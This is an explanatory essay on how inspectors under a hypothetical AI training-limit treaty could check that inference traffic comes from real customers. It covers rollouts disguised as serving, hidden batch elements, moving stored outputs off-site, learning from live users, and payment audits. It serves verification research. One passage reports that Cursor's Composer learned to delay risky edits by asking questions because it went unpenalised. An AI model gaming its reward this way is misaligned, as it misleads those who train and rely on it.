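# Checking that AI inference traffic comes from real external users

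## Why an inspector needs to know who sends the requests

AI inference traffic consists of the requests sent to a trained AI model and the answers it returns. In a commercial service, the requests come from customers, such as a person typing a question into a chat window or a company whose software calls the model thousands of times a day. Checking that this traffic comes from real external users means gathering evidence that people or organisations outside the data-centre operator's control sent the requests for their own purposes.

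The need for such a check would arise under a kind of international agreement that researchers have discussed but states have not concluded. Its signatories would limit the training of new AI models and leave companies free to sell the use of models that already exist. A data centre full of busy chips would then comply if the chips were answering customers, and might be in breach if they were producing material for the next model. The operator runs the data centre and claims to be serving customers. The inspector checks that claim on behalf of another state or an international body. (Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier", terms from computer security.)

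### Training, inference and serving

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. Training changes these weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. In post-training, it then learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Inference uses the weights without changing them. The chips take a prompt, compute a likely next token (a word or part of a word), add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Inference on prompts from users is called serving.

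States might want to limit AI training without limiting serving, because training can produce a more capable model whose risks nobody has yet measured. Serving, which means answering requests with an existing model, provides much of AI's commercial and public value. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines an agreement that caps the computation used in any training run. The paper chose this example partly because the size of a pre-training run sometimes serves as a proxy for risk. One safeguard it finds promising is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside, with enough bandwidth for the text of answers but too little for gradients, the weight adjustments that chips exchange when many of them train one model together.

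Some proposals would also restrict serving. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, includes a hypothetical rule that would halt both further development and large-scale deployment of a model for as long as it poses unmanageable security risks. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training but add that states may later have to cover post-training or inference too. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

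### How reinforcement learning uses inference

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the engineering literature, describes it as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating.

The loop starts with a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming exercises. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each task. With *B* tasks and *G* answers per task, one pass produces *B* × *G* rollouts. He, Li and colleagues (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the technology company ByteDance, report in *History Rhymes* that *G* is usually 16 in their production systems. The prompts at this stage are "pre-defined" (*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N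 Speculation*, 2025). The developer chose them beforehand, and no customer is waiting for the answers.

The next step is to score each rollout. A program may run tests on the code or compare the result with a known solution. Where no such check exists, a second model or human raters judge the answer. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each rollout with the others for the same task. If *r* is a rollout's score, *μ* the average score in its group and *σ* the standard deviation, the rollout's "advantage" is (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if two of four answers are right (score 1) and two are wrong (score 0), the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong,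 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took just as much compute.

In the update, the training software changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely. It then copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next batch begins.

Only the update changes the weights. Generating the rollouts is inference, and He and colleagues call it that. According to Gholipour and colleagues, developers often generate rollouts with the same software they use for serving, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang.

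Generation also takes up a large part of the whole job, and the share grows with the length of the answers. He and colleagues trained models with 32 billion weights, using GRPO and the veRL software framework, and allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model; with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts took up to 70% of computational resources with the same 16,000-token limit. For Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights, *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports between 58.0% and 71.4% of step time over the first 20 training steps, with a mean of 64.3%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) puts the share at 50% or more for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four A40 chips, once the batch is large enough. Gholipour and colleagues measured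 the lowest share, 49% of the time with short, production-style answers, and 58% with long chains of reasoning.

Most of these figures are shares of elapsed time, which can differ a good deal from shares of calculation because a few very long answers hold up each batch. In one step that He and colleagues monitored, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Time is still the relevant unit for an inspector who counts chip-hours. Taking the figures at face value, an operator who could pass off rollouts as serving would still have to hide roughly a third of the job for the 7-billion-weight model, and roughly a tenth for the 32-billion-weight mathematics model. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest commercial models, since the measurements with a stated model size stop at 32 billion weights. *SortedRL* predicts that the rollout share will rise as models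 take on longer tasks with many turns.

Rollouts are one kind of synthetic data, which is text that a model writes and a developer then uses for training. A developer could have a strong model work through a million problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train a different model on them months later in another building. Reinforcement learning links generation and model updates in a loop that an inspector could notice, but training on stored synthetic data may involve no such loop.

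### The gap in checking declared work

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into declared uses of computing power (those the operator has reported) and undeclared ones. For declared uses, the inspector must establish that the models and outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the inspector must establish that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody is running hidden ones. If compliant activities account for all large-scale use of AI chips (which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips over several months), there can be no large violation. Scher and Thiergart describe the same reasoning for a single site. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector verifies the entries, and the operator then argues that too few unverified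 chip-hours are left for a forbidden training run.

Suppose an operator declares that it used 10,000 chips for a month to serve a coding assistant, but it wrote all the prompts itself. It sent half a million programming exercises 16 times each under the names of invented customers, then used a test program to mark the eight million answers so that it could train on the good ones. An inspector draws a random sample from the log and has it run again on the declared model, a check known as re-execution. Every output matches, and the chip count and hours are correct. The inspector has correctly confirmed which model ran and what it produced, and records the chip-hours as verified. Only the customer names in the log are false, and re-execution doesn't check them.

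An inspector would find it hard to treat the sender as one more property of the declared data. Baker and colleagues count users' prompts among the data that rules may cover, but they consider only rules that can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data and code. Authorship is hard to measure in a prompt, since a student and an operator's training team can send the same exercise, word for word. Evidence about the sender has to come from outside the prompt, such as from a payment, an account, a person who remembers sending the request, or a network that carried it.

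Re-execution constrains the operator more than the example suggests. The weights change with every update in the reinforcement-learning loop, so an operator who declared one fixed model would soon log outputs that the declared model cannot reproduce. The operator could declare a long series of new versions, which would invite questions, or collect rollouts from a frozen model. Those rollouts become less useful as the model in training diverges from the frozen one, and Gholipour and colleagues list such stale data among the main difficulties of the field. Still, many training systems tolerate some delay. The constraint hardly matters for synthetic data, because the model that generates the data and the model trained on it may be different from the start.

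The pattern of work may also help an inspector tell training from serving users. Gholipour and colleagues point out that a trainer has a whole batch of tasks from the start and can run them in any order, whereas users' requests arrive when users send them. Training also repeats tasks. He and colleagues report 50 to 100 passes through the same prompts in a complete run. But these are habits of developers who want to train quickly and have nothing to hide. An operator under inspection could train somewhat more slowly to look more like a service.

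The example also assumes, in the inspector's favor, that the other checks work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the approaches they review are years from use. They also think it will likely be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption alone.

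A company can have ordinary reasons to send requests to its own models, such as testing them or using them for office work. An agreement would have to specify which internal uses it allows and who counts as an external user.

### Where international talks stand

No publicly known international agreement in force limits AI training while permitting AI services, and none requires an operator to prove that the requests it receives come from real users. The most prominent talks are between the United States and China.

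Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel through which each side can contact the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' wording, which differs mainly in what they call the dialogue. The US calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while China calls it an "AI Dialogue". The quoted passages don't mention limits on training or inspections of data centres. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

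The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

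Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear from press coverage of the summit whether the dialogue itself held a formal session in November.

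After the summit, Trump told a reporter that the United States and China both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. But he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two countries might set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but did not expect them to negotiate over comprehensive AI governance. A limit on training, enforced by inspectors, would go well beyond a notification system. The two presidents are next due to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

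## What counts as a real external user, and what proving it would show

No treaty text yet defines an external user. An operator who wants to pass off its own requests as a customer's can invent the customer, own the customer or hire the customer, and a definition needs a test against each. A request comes from a real external user if:

1. a person or organisation exists that sent the request, or that authorised the software that sent it;
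2. the operator does not control that person or organisation; and
3. that person or organisation wants the answer for its own purposes.

The invented customers behind the half-million programming exercises in the earlier example fail the existence test. Control means the power to decide what the other party sends. Owning a company gives the operator that power, and employing a person or being a small firm's only client can too. A price cut may bring in many more requests, but it is not control, because the customers still decide what to ask.

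Purpose is harder to observe. A rough way to apply the test is to ask whether the sender would complain if the answer never arrived. A student who wanted help with a proof would complain, but a contractor whom the operator pays per prompt would have little reason to, since the payment doesn't depend on the answer.

The control test also has to cover the model's developer, and anyone acting for the developer, as well as the operator. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern AI after training, distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it, the end user, and the party who adapts it. These are often different organisations. Suppose a cloud company runs the building and an AI laboratory rents the chips. The laboratory exists, the cloud company does not control it, and it has its own purposes, so it would pass all three tests as an external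 user even while generating rollouts around the clock.

The definition of an external user can also be so strict that hardly anyone qualifies. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for a worst case in which a government and all its domestic companies collude. In that case, the operator could count only foreign users as external.

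### Hard cases

| Sender | Exists? | Outside the operator's control? | Wants the answer for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of the operator | Yes | No | Often |
| Employee using the public product | Yes | Off duty | Off duty |
| Free user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer spending credits from the operator | Yes | If the credits come without instructions | If the credits come without instructions |
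| Contractor paid to write prompts | Yes | Not as regards the prompts | No |
| Reseller | Yes | Yes | No, but its customers may |
| Software agent acting for a customer | The customer does | Depends on who makes the agent | The customer wants the result |
| Rival laboratory buying training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A subsidiary can fail the control test even when its use of the model is harmless. For example, a delivery business owned by a cloud company might use the model to sort complaints about late parcels. The simplest treatment is to declare such work as internal use, with its own limit, and exclude it from the figures for external users. Part-ownership is harder to classify. An agreement could use the existing accounting rules for deciding when one company controls another, but those rules would not cover a start-up that depends entirely on the operator's contracts if the operator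 holds no shares in it.

An employee can be a customer at one time and a tester at another. An engineer who asks for a recipe in the evening is a customer, but is testing when they use the same account at work to try fifty prompts that confused the previous version of the model. An account record may not show which is which. Misclassifying this use is probably tolerable as long as people are typing by hand, because a company's staff cannot keep thousands of chips busy that way, but it is not tolerable once an employee's account runs software.

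A real external user doesn't have to pay. Someone who uses a free chatbot to draft a letter passes all three tests, although the inspector will find no bank record of it. Credits work like a discount if a start-up can spend them on whatever it likes. If the operator grants them on condition that the start-up runs a list of programming exercises, the start-up is acting as a contractor. In both cases the money returns to the operator, so the inspector would have to read the conditions attached to the credits to tell the two apart.

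Companies commonly pay outsiders for training material. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post from the code-editor company Cursor, says that most other providers of language models train on static datasets or use paid labelers. A firm that does such work may have hundreds of clients and no ownership ties to the operator. A check of company registers would find no link between the two, but the requests the firm sends under contract still count as the operator's own. The same firm may also use the model for its bookkeeping, and those requests are genuine external use.

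When an operator sells through a reseller, it may see a single account that sends millions of requests, while the people who want the answers are the reseller's customers. The tests have to apply to those customers. Confirming that the reseller is a real, independent company does little to show who they are, and the reseller's records may be in a country that has not joined the agreement.

The existence test is harder to apply when software agents send the requests. Suppose a customer tells an agent to replace an outdated component throughout a large program, and the agent sends three hundred requests in an hour. No person typed those requests or will remember them, but the customer can confirm the task, so it makes sense to count the task instead. Ansari sees a related difficulty for identity checks on buyers of computing power. In training, these checks usually deal with large, identifiable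 customers who commit to long jobs, but in inference they would have to handle a high volume of small requests, many of them generated by programs.

The problem is worse if the agent is the operator's own product. The customer then supplies one sentence, and the operator's software generates the other three hundred prompts and controls how many are sent. All of them may serve the customer's task. But an operator who wanted more output of a certain kind could have the agent make a few dozen extra attempts, and the customer could not notice.

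The rival laboratory uses the answers to develop a model, but it is a real external user by any reasonable definition and passes every test. It passes honestly if it buys access under its own name, though some buyers who copy a model this way use fraudulent accounts. A stricter definition could not exclude the laboratory without also excluding ordinary customers, because the relevant difference is how they use the answers afterwards.

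### From real users to permitted use

Suppose the inspector has settled all these cases and is satisfied with the operator's customers. The operator still needs an argument to get from there to the conclusion that its chips did nothing forbidden:

1. The requests came from external users.
2. Answering those requests took up the compute that the operator declared as serving.
3. Nobody uses the answers to develop a restricted model.

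Therefore the declared compute did not go into restricted development.

Evidence about users supports only premise 1. A payment or a customer's confirmation can establish who asked, but not how much computation answering took or where copies of the answer went.

Premises 2 and 3 would be enough without premise 1. If all the compute went into answering requests, and nobody trains on the answers, it doesn't matter who sent the requests. Checking the users helps because premise 3 is so hard to check directly. Re-execution can confirm that a computation was run as declared, but Cankaya concedes that the intended purpose of a computation can be hard to define in a program. A customer with a use for the answer at least gives the inspector an innocent explanation of why the chips produced it. If the operator wrote the request itself, it must have wanted the answer for some other purpose.

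Evidence about users is therefore more informative when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. If half the customers turn out not to exist, the inspector has a strong reason to ask what happened to half the output, whereas if they all exist, the inspector has ruled out only one way of cheating.

Larger sites require more precise checks. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips over several months. If 2,000 chips are misdeclared at a site with 10,000, they are a fifth of the total, and a fairly rough survey of customers might reveal the problem. At a site with 100,000 chips they are 2%, and the inspector would have to be right about nearly every large account.

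### Extra answers to a genuine request

Premise 2 can fail even when every customer is real. Suppose a customer asks a coding assistant to repair a function. The model writes sixteen repairs, and the operator sends one back and stores the other fifteen. The customer has paid and would confirm sending the request, but about 94% of the generated text never reached them. Group relative policy optimisation, the training method described earlier, needs this kind of material: many attempts at one task, which a program can score by running tests. Because the customer supplied the task, the operator did not have to write it.

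However, sixteen attempts don't prove that anything improper happened, because a service may generate several answers and return the best one. Ansari lists repeated sampling, along with longer reasoning, among the ways to get more capability out of a finished model, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. A rule allowing only one answer per request would therefore forbid a legitimate product.

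The inspector could instead check the software that produces the answers. Cankaya's list of rules that states might adopt includes commitments to the "scaffolding", the software around a model that decides how to call it and what to do with its outputs. With such a commitment, the inspector could re-run a sampled request through the declared software and see whether it requests sixteen answers and compares them all. That would catch an operator whose declared service needs only one answer, but it would not show that the fifteen unused answers were deleted.

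An operator might also leave the extra answers out of the log. Chips process many requests together in a batch, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists unreported batch elements as one way to hide computation. The paper's remedy uses the rounding that chips do as they calculate. The rounded result can depend on the batch size, the hardware, the software, the weights and how the operator divides the work among chips. An inspector who knows all of these can reproduce an output exactly. According to Cankaya, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and the operator can log it as a single whole number at each step. If an operator reported a batch of eight but ran sixteen, the last digits of the inspector's result could differ from the original. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction on a model with 4 billion weights, but describes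 the software as a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed.

Even a complete log may not rule out hidden work. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the declared job strictly requires, and an operator might hide forbidden work in the difference. They add that this may not matter if the bandwidth between groups of chips is limited, because the limit makes it infeasible for a group to take part in a larger training run, however efficient its declared work is. But a bandwidth limit that allows answers to be sent to customers would also allow rollouts to be sent out.

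The volumes are small. If the eight million answers in the earlier example averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 40 billion tokens, or about 160 gigabytes at four characters per token, which would fit on one portable drive.

Stored answers have to reach the machines that will train on them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment that would record a timestamped cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the operator could later match its declared work to those fingerprints, the inspector could be satisfied that no undeclared computation had taken place in the cluster. The fifteen spare repairs would show up as unexplained traffic if the operator sent them out openly, but they might go unnoticed if sent as ordinary replies to a colluding customer. If someone carried them out on a drive, they would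 not cross the network at all. Cankaya's design therefore treats guards and physical inspection as a prerequisite.

A more radical proposal is to check the workload instead of the users. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* defines a property that, it argues, inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. The intuition is that a chatbot's answer depends only on fixed weights and its own prompt, whereas a training step has to combine information from many examples. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the proposed checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to evade them. An inspector with such a proof for every site would have much less need to know who the customers were. However, the proof probably would not distinguish rollouts from replies to customers, because a rollout from a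 frozen model also depends only on fixed weights and a prompt.

### Learning from live users

Cursor's accounts of its training show how premise 3 can fail in an ordinary business with real customers. Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. One of them, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor, and they press the Tab key to accept a suggestion. In September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

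Jain explains how these requests become training material. In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real formula also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

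The method's mathematics requires that the suggestions come from the model being trained, so Cursor releases each new version to its users, tracks which suggestions they accept and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which would cover about 25 to 33 million requests if they came in evenly through the day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

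In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor turns those responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it. In comparisons on live users, the training raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

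These users are real in that they exist, Cursor does not control them, and they want their code to work. The computation that answered them also produced the rollouts, so there is no separate rollout phase to disguise. An operator who trained this way under an agreement would get the rollouts, often the larger part of the training job, as a by-product of permitted services and would only have to hide the weight updates.

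Real users may be better for training than simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and that simulated users introduce errors that real users do not. They also argue that people trying to get work done are harder to fool than an artificial benchmark. If they are right, a developer has an incentive to recruit real users to train on, and proof that the users are real would be poor evidence that no training is going on.

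It is unclear how common Cursor's practice is at other companies. Jain called it unusual in 2025 and said that most providers released new models only every few months. But this was Cursor's own account of how it differed from its competitors, and it is more than a year old. An inspector may also find it harder to notice a slower cycle, in which a company trains its next model on a year of stored conversations.

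A company's terms of service may state whether it can train on customers' conversations, and this can differ between personal accounts and business contracts or depend on a setting the user chooses. The terms would help an inspector identify which conversations the operator claims a right to use, but they are weaker evidence of which ones it has actually used. A user who allows training gives up only their own claim against the company, not the claims of the other states that a limit on training is supposed to protect.

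### Rules on storing and reusing answers

An agreement could forbid operators from training on answers they had declared as serving, and require them to delete the logs after a set time. But deletion would conflict with inspection. In Cankaya's design, the inspector receives only commitments, and the operator keeps the readable records to produce on request. The inspector may return years later with better software, which Cankaya counts as an advantage because a cheat would have to anticipate methods that do not yet exist. If the operator deleted the records after thirty days, the inspector could not check them after that. Keeping the records in a sealed store that only the inspection equipment could read might prevent training while still allowing later inspection, but someone would have to guard the store as carefully as the equipment.

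Deletion is also hard to prove. Cankaya describes a method in which the inspector fills a device's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it under a deadline. A device that still held old logs would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that the process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for the drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has run early experiments. The method checks one device at a time and cannot rule out a copy of the logs elsewhere.

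The inspector could also check the models instead of the logs. If Cursor's model were updated while it was declared fixed, re-execution would reveal the change. One of Cankaya's illustrative rules goes further, requiring developers to commit every saved version of a model, with the data used to train it, to at least one independent body. The inspector could then draw requests from the serving log and search for them in the committed training data, inside a secure facility that reported only whether there was a match. A match would be direct evidence against premise 3.

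At one version every five hours, Composer alone could produce about 1,750 versions a year, and Tab, at one every 1.5 to 2 hours, could produce between 4,400 and 5,800. Committing to each version takes little effort, but Cankaya's list also includes a rule that models must win approval before deployment, possibly by passing a standard set of tests. Thousands of approvals a year would leave only a few hours for each. Cursor runs its own tests within the five-hour cycle, so automatic checks at that pace are feasible, but it tests for regressions in a product, not for dangers to other states.

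An operator could evade the comparison by rewording the conversations before training on them, or by training a model it never declared. The inspector would then have to search for undeclared training again, and people may be the best source. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple, with precedents in other fields, but of unclear effectiveness. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Learning from live users involves more people than one might expect. Jackson and colleagues describe software in the editor, data systems behind it, a training loop and a fast route for releasing new versions, all maintained by engineers who would know what the system was for.

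### Permitting some learning from users

States could also decide that small updates are acceptable and drop the strict form of premise 3. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a template. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, cap post-training at 10²³, and monitor runs above 10²². Inspectors would check that monitored runs used only approved methods. Under such a scheme, an operator could openly declare that it learns from its users, and inspectors would check the size and method of the updates.

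If the agreement's limits applied to each training update separately, a developer could train indefinitely in small updates without reaching any of them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. A hypothetical model that uses 30 billion weights for each token and learns from 5 billion tokens per update would therefore need 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁹), or 9 × 10²⁰ operations, for each update. That is less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin. With a new update every five hours, however, the cumulative total would pass 10²² operations on the third day and 10²³ after a little over three weeks.

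The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward. A fixed allowance would also become looser over time. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an allowance that states considered harmless when they signed would allow 27 times as much effective training three years later.

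## Payment records

Financial auditors routinely check payments, and an inspector could use their methods to find out whether an AI service has real customers. Applying these methods to AI traffic is a proposal.

Suppose an insurance firm uses a model to summarise claims. In March its software sends 1.2 million requests, totalling 4 billion tokens. At $5 per million tokens, the firm owes $20,000. The firm's own books, the bank's record of the transfer, and the operator's invoice and usage record should then all agree.

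The bank's record is the hardest of these for the operator to alter, because another company keeps it. It shows that $20,000 left an account in the firm's name, and the bank will normally have checked who opened that account. It doesn't show where the firm got the money. If the firm pays by card, the inspector also needs the card processor's breakdown to find the $20,000, because the processor typically pools payments from many customers, deducts a fee and sends the operator a lump sum.

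The invoice connects the money to a quantity of tokens, and the usage record connects that quantity to particular requests. The operator writes both, so they become useful once the inspector has matched them with the bank's record. An operator who added its own requests to the firm's account would then have to bill the firm for them or explain why the sums don't add up. The firm's books show that it recorded a purchase, and perhaps which department made it. Only the firm's staff can explain what it wanted the answers for.

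An inspector should pick requests from the usage record and check who paid for each one. Starting with the payments and tracing each to a usage record would turn up only paying customers. It would miss the half-million programming exercises in the earlier example, because nobody paid for them. To pass a check that starts from usage, an operator with invented customers would have to forge evidence of payment or arrange for somebody to make a real payment.

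### Asking the bank or the customer directly

Auditors counter forged evidence with external confirmation, which means asking a third party, such as a bank or customer, to confirm a record. The current US rules are in *AS 2310*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

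Under the standard, the auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends each request directly to the third party and receives the reply directly. If the company handled the correspondence, it could answer in the bank's place. The auditor should be suspicious of a reply that comes from a different address or doesn't identify the sender. An electronic service may carry the messages unless the company can override the service's safeguards, for instance through ownership. When the PCAOB replaced its previous standard, its notice in the Federal Register (2023) cited enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

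The international counterpart, ISA 505, also requires the auditor to control the requests. If the company refuses to let the auditor contact someone, the auditor must ask why and consider whether the refusal points to fraud. An agreement on AI could copy that rule, since an operator will sometimes, but not always, have a legitimate reason to keep an inspector away from a customer.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why the channel matters. Wirecard had reported €1.9 billion in escrow accounts, which a third party holds on a company's behalf, at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, had seen statements for the accounts, but the banks later told EY that the statements were spurious, according to Fortune (2020). The accounting firm KPMG, which carried out a special audit, could not confirm that the money had ever existed. Inquirer Business' *Wirecard scandal*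 reports that one of the banks said the document attributed to it carried forged signatures of bank officers. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system, according to DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines* (2020).

Wirecard had been disputing critical press reports since February 2019, but disclosed the problem with the accounts only in June 2020. The banks denied the accounts as soon as they answered directly. An inspector should therefore treat a bank statement that arrives through the operator as the operator's own document, and ask the bank. EY said that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud involving several parties around the world, and a dishonest bank employee could indeed have answered a direct request falsely. Asking the bank would also help less in a country where the state controls the banks.

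The inspector can also ask customers what they paid. The request can state a figure for the customer to confirm or leave a blank for the customer to fill in. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may produce more reliable evidence but fewer replies, because they take more effort. A third kind of request, the negative confirmation, asks for a reply only if the customer disagrees. Under the PCAOB's standard, negative confirmations aren't sufficient on their own. Here they would mislead the inspector, because an invented customer would never object and the inspector would count the silence as agreement.

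Many real customers won't reply to any request. The auditor must then follow up and, if that fails, look for other evidence, such as a later payment, a signed contract or a shipping document. The shipping document is valuable because an outside carrier issues it. An AI service delivers its answers over the internet, where the usual record of delivery is the operator's own log. That leaves payments and contracts, which an operator's accomplice can supply. It would be safer for an inspector to leave an unresponsive customer's chip-hours unverified than to accept a bank transfer in place of a reply. This rule would be hard on honest operators whose customers don't respond, so an agreement would need to set a tolerable share of unverified work.

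### Customers who pay with the operator's money

Confirmation is much weaker when the customer cooperates with the operator, because the bank will truthfully confirm the payment and the customer will say whatever the operator wants.

Suppose an operator pays $10 million to a supplier for "data services". The supplier passes the money to several shell companies, which spend it on access to the operator's model. The operator has its money back and has recorded $10 million in sales. If it does this ten times, it records $100 million in sales using the same $10 million. The only real expenses are bank charges, card fees, taxes and the accomplices' cut. If these take 3% of each round, the operator loses $300,000 per round, or $3 million over ten rounds.

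The same arithmetic gives the cost of hiding the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, which would run for 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. Assuming for illustration that genuine customers would pay $3 per chip-hour, the operator would need $21.6 million in false sales, which would cost about $650,000 at 3% friction. The operator could reduce this cost by giving the shell companies a large discount, so an inspector should compare what different customers pay per token.

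Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain whose customers order and pay through an app, committed this kind of fraud. Its internal investigation, summarised in *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation* (2020), found that the chief executive, the chief operating officer and some of their staff took part in fabricating sales from April 2019. The money for these sales reached the company through third parties tied to employees or related parties. The false revenue for 2019 came to 2.12 billion yuan, rising from 0.25 billion in the second quarter to 0.70 billion in the third and 1.17 billion in the fourth.

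In *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the scheme ran until January 2020 and involved more than $300 million in false sales. Luckin overstated its revenue by about 28% in the second quarter of 2019 and 45% in the third, and raised more than $864 million from investors during the fraud. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

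Restaurant Business' *Luckin Coffee agrees to $180M SEC fine to settle fraud allegations* describes three schemes from the SEC's complaint, all of which relied on coupons that customers could exchange for drinks. In one, employees, relatives and others moved money into accounts on the payment apps WeChat and Alipay to buy coupons. Another used four corporate accounts. The largest used shell companies that signed sham agreements to buy coupons for resale. Luckin then recorded fake orders against the coupons.

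Luckin Coffee also backed up the fake sales with other records. According to the SEC, employees created a fake database of operations, altered bank records and inflated expenses by more than $190 million. *Luckin Coffee Booked Millions of Fake Orders Among Other Wrongdoing, Watchdog Says* (Liao, 2020) reports that China's market regulator counted 123 million false orders and found falsified records of consumption. An auditor who traced one of these sales from the order to the bank might have found every document in place.

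On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets against companies it distrusts, published allegations against Luckin Coffee based on customer counts from thousands of store videos and receipts, according to *Luckin Coffee Inc. (LK) Accused of Misleading Shareholders*, law firm Robbins LLP's summary of a shareholder complaint. Luckin denied the allegations but admitted the fraud in April. The SEC says the misconduct came to light during the annual external audit.

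An AI operator that faked customers would be harder to catch by this kind of counting. Luckin's false orders involved no customers or coffee, so its sales did not match the activity in its shops. The AI operator's chips would have done the work it billed for, so its payments would match that work.

### Making circular payments more expensive

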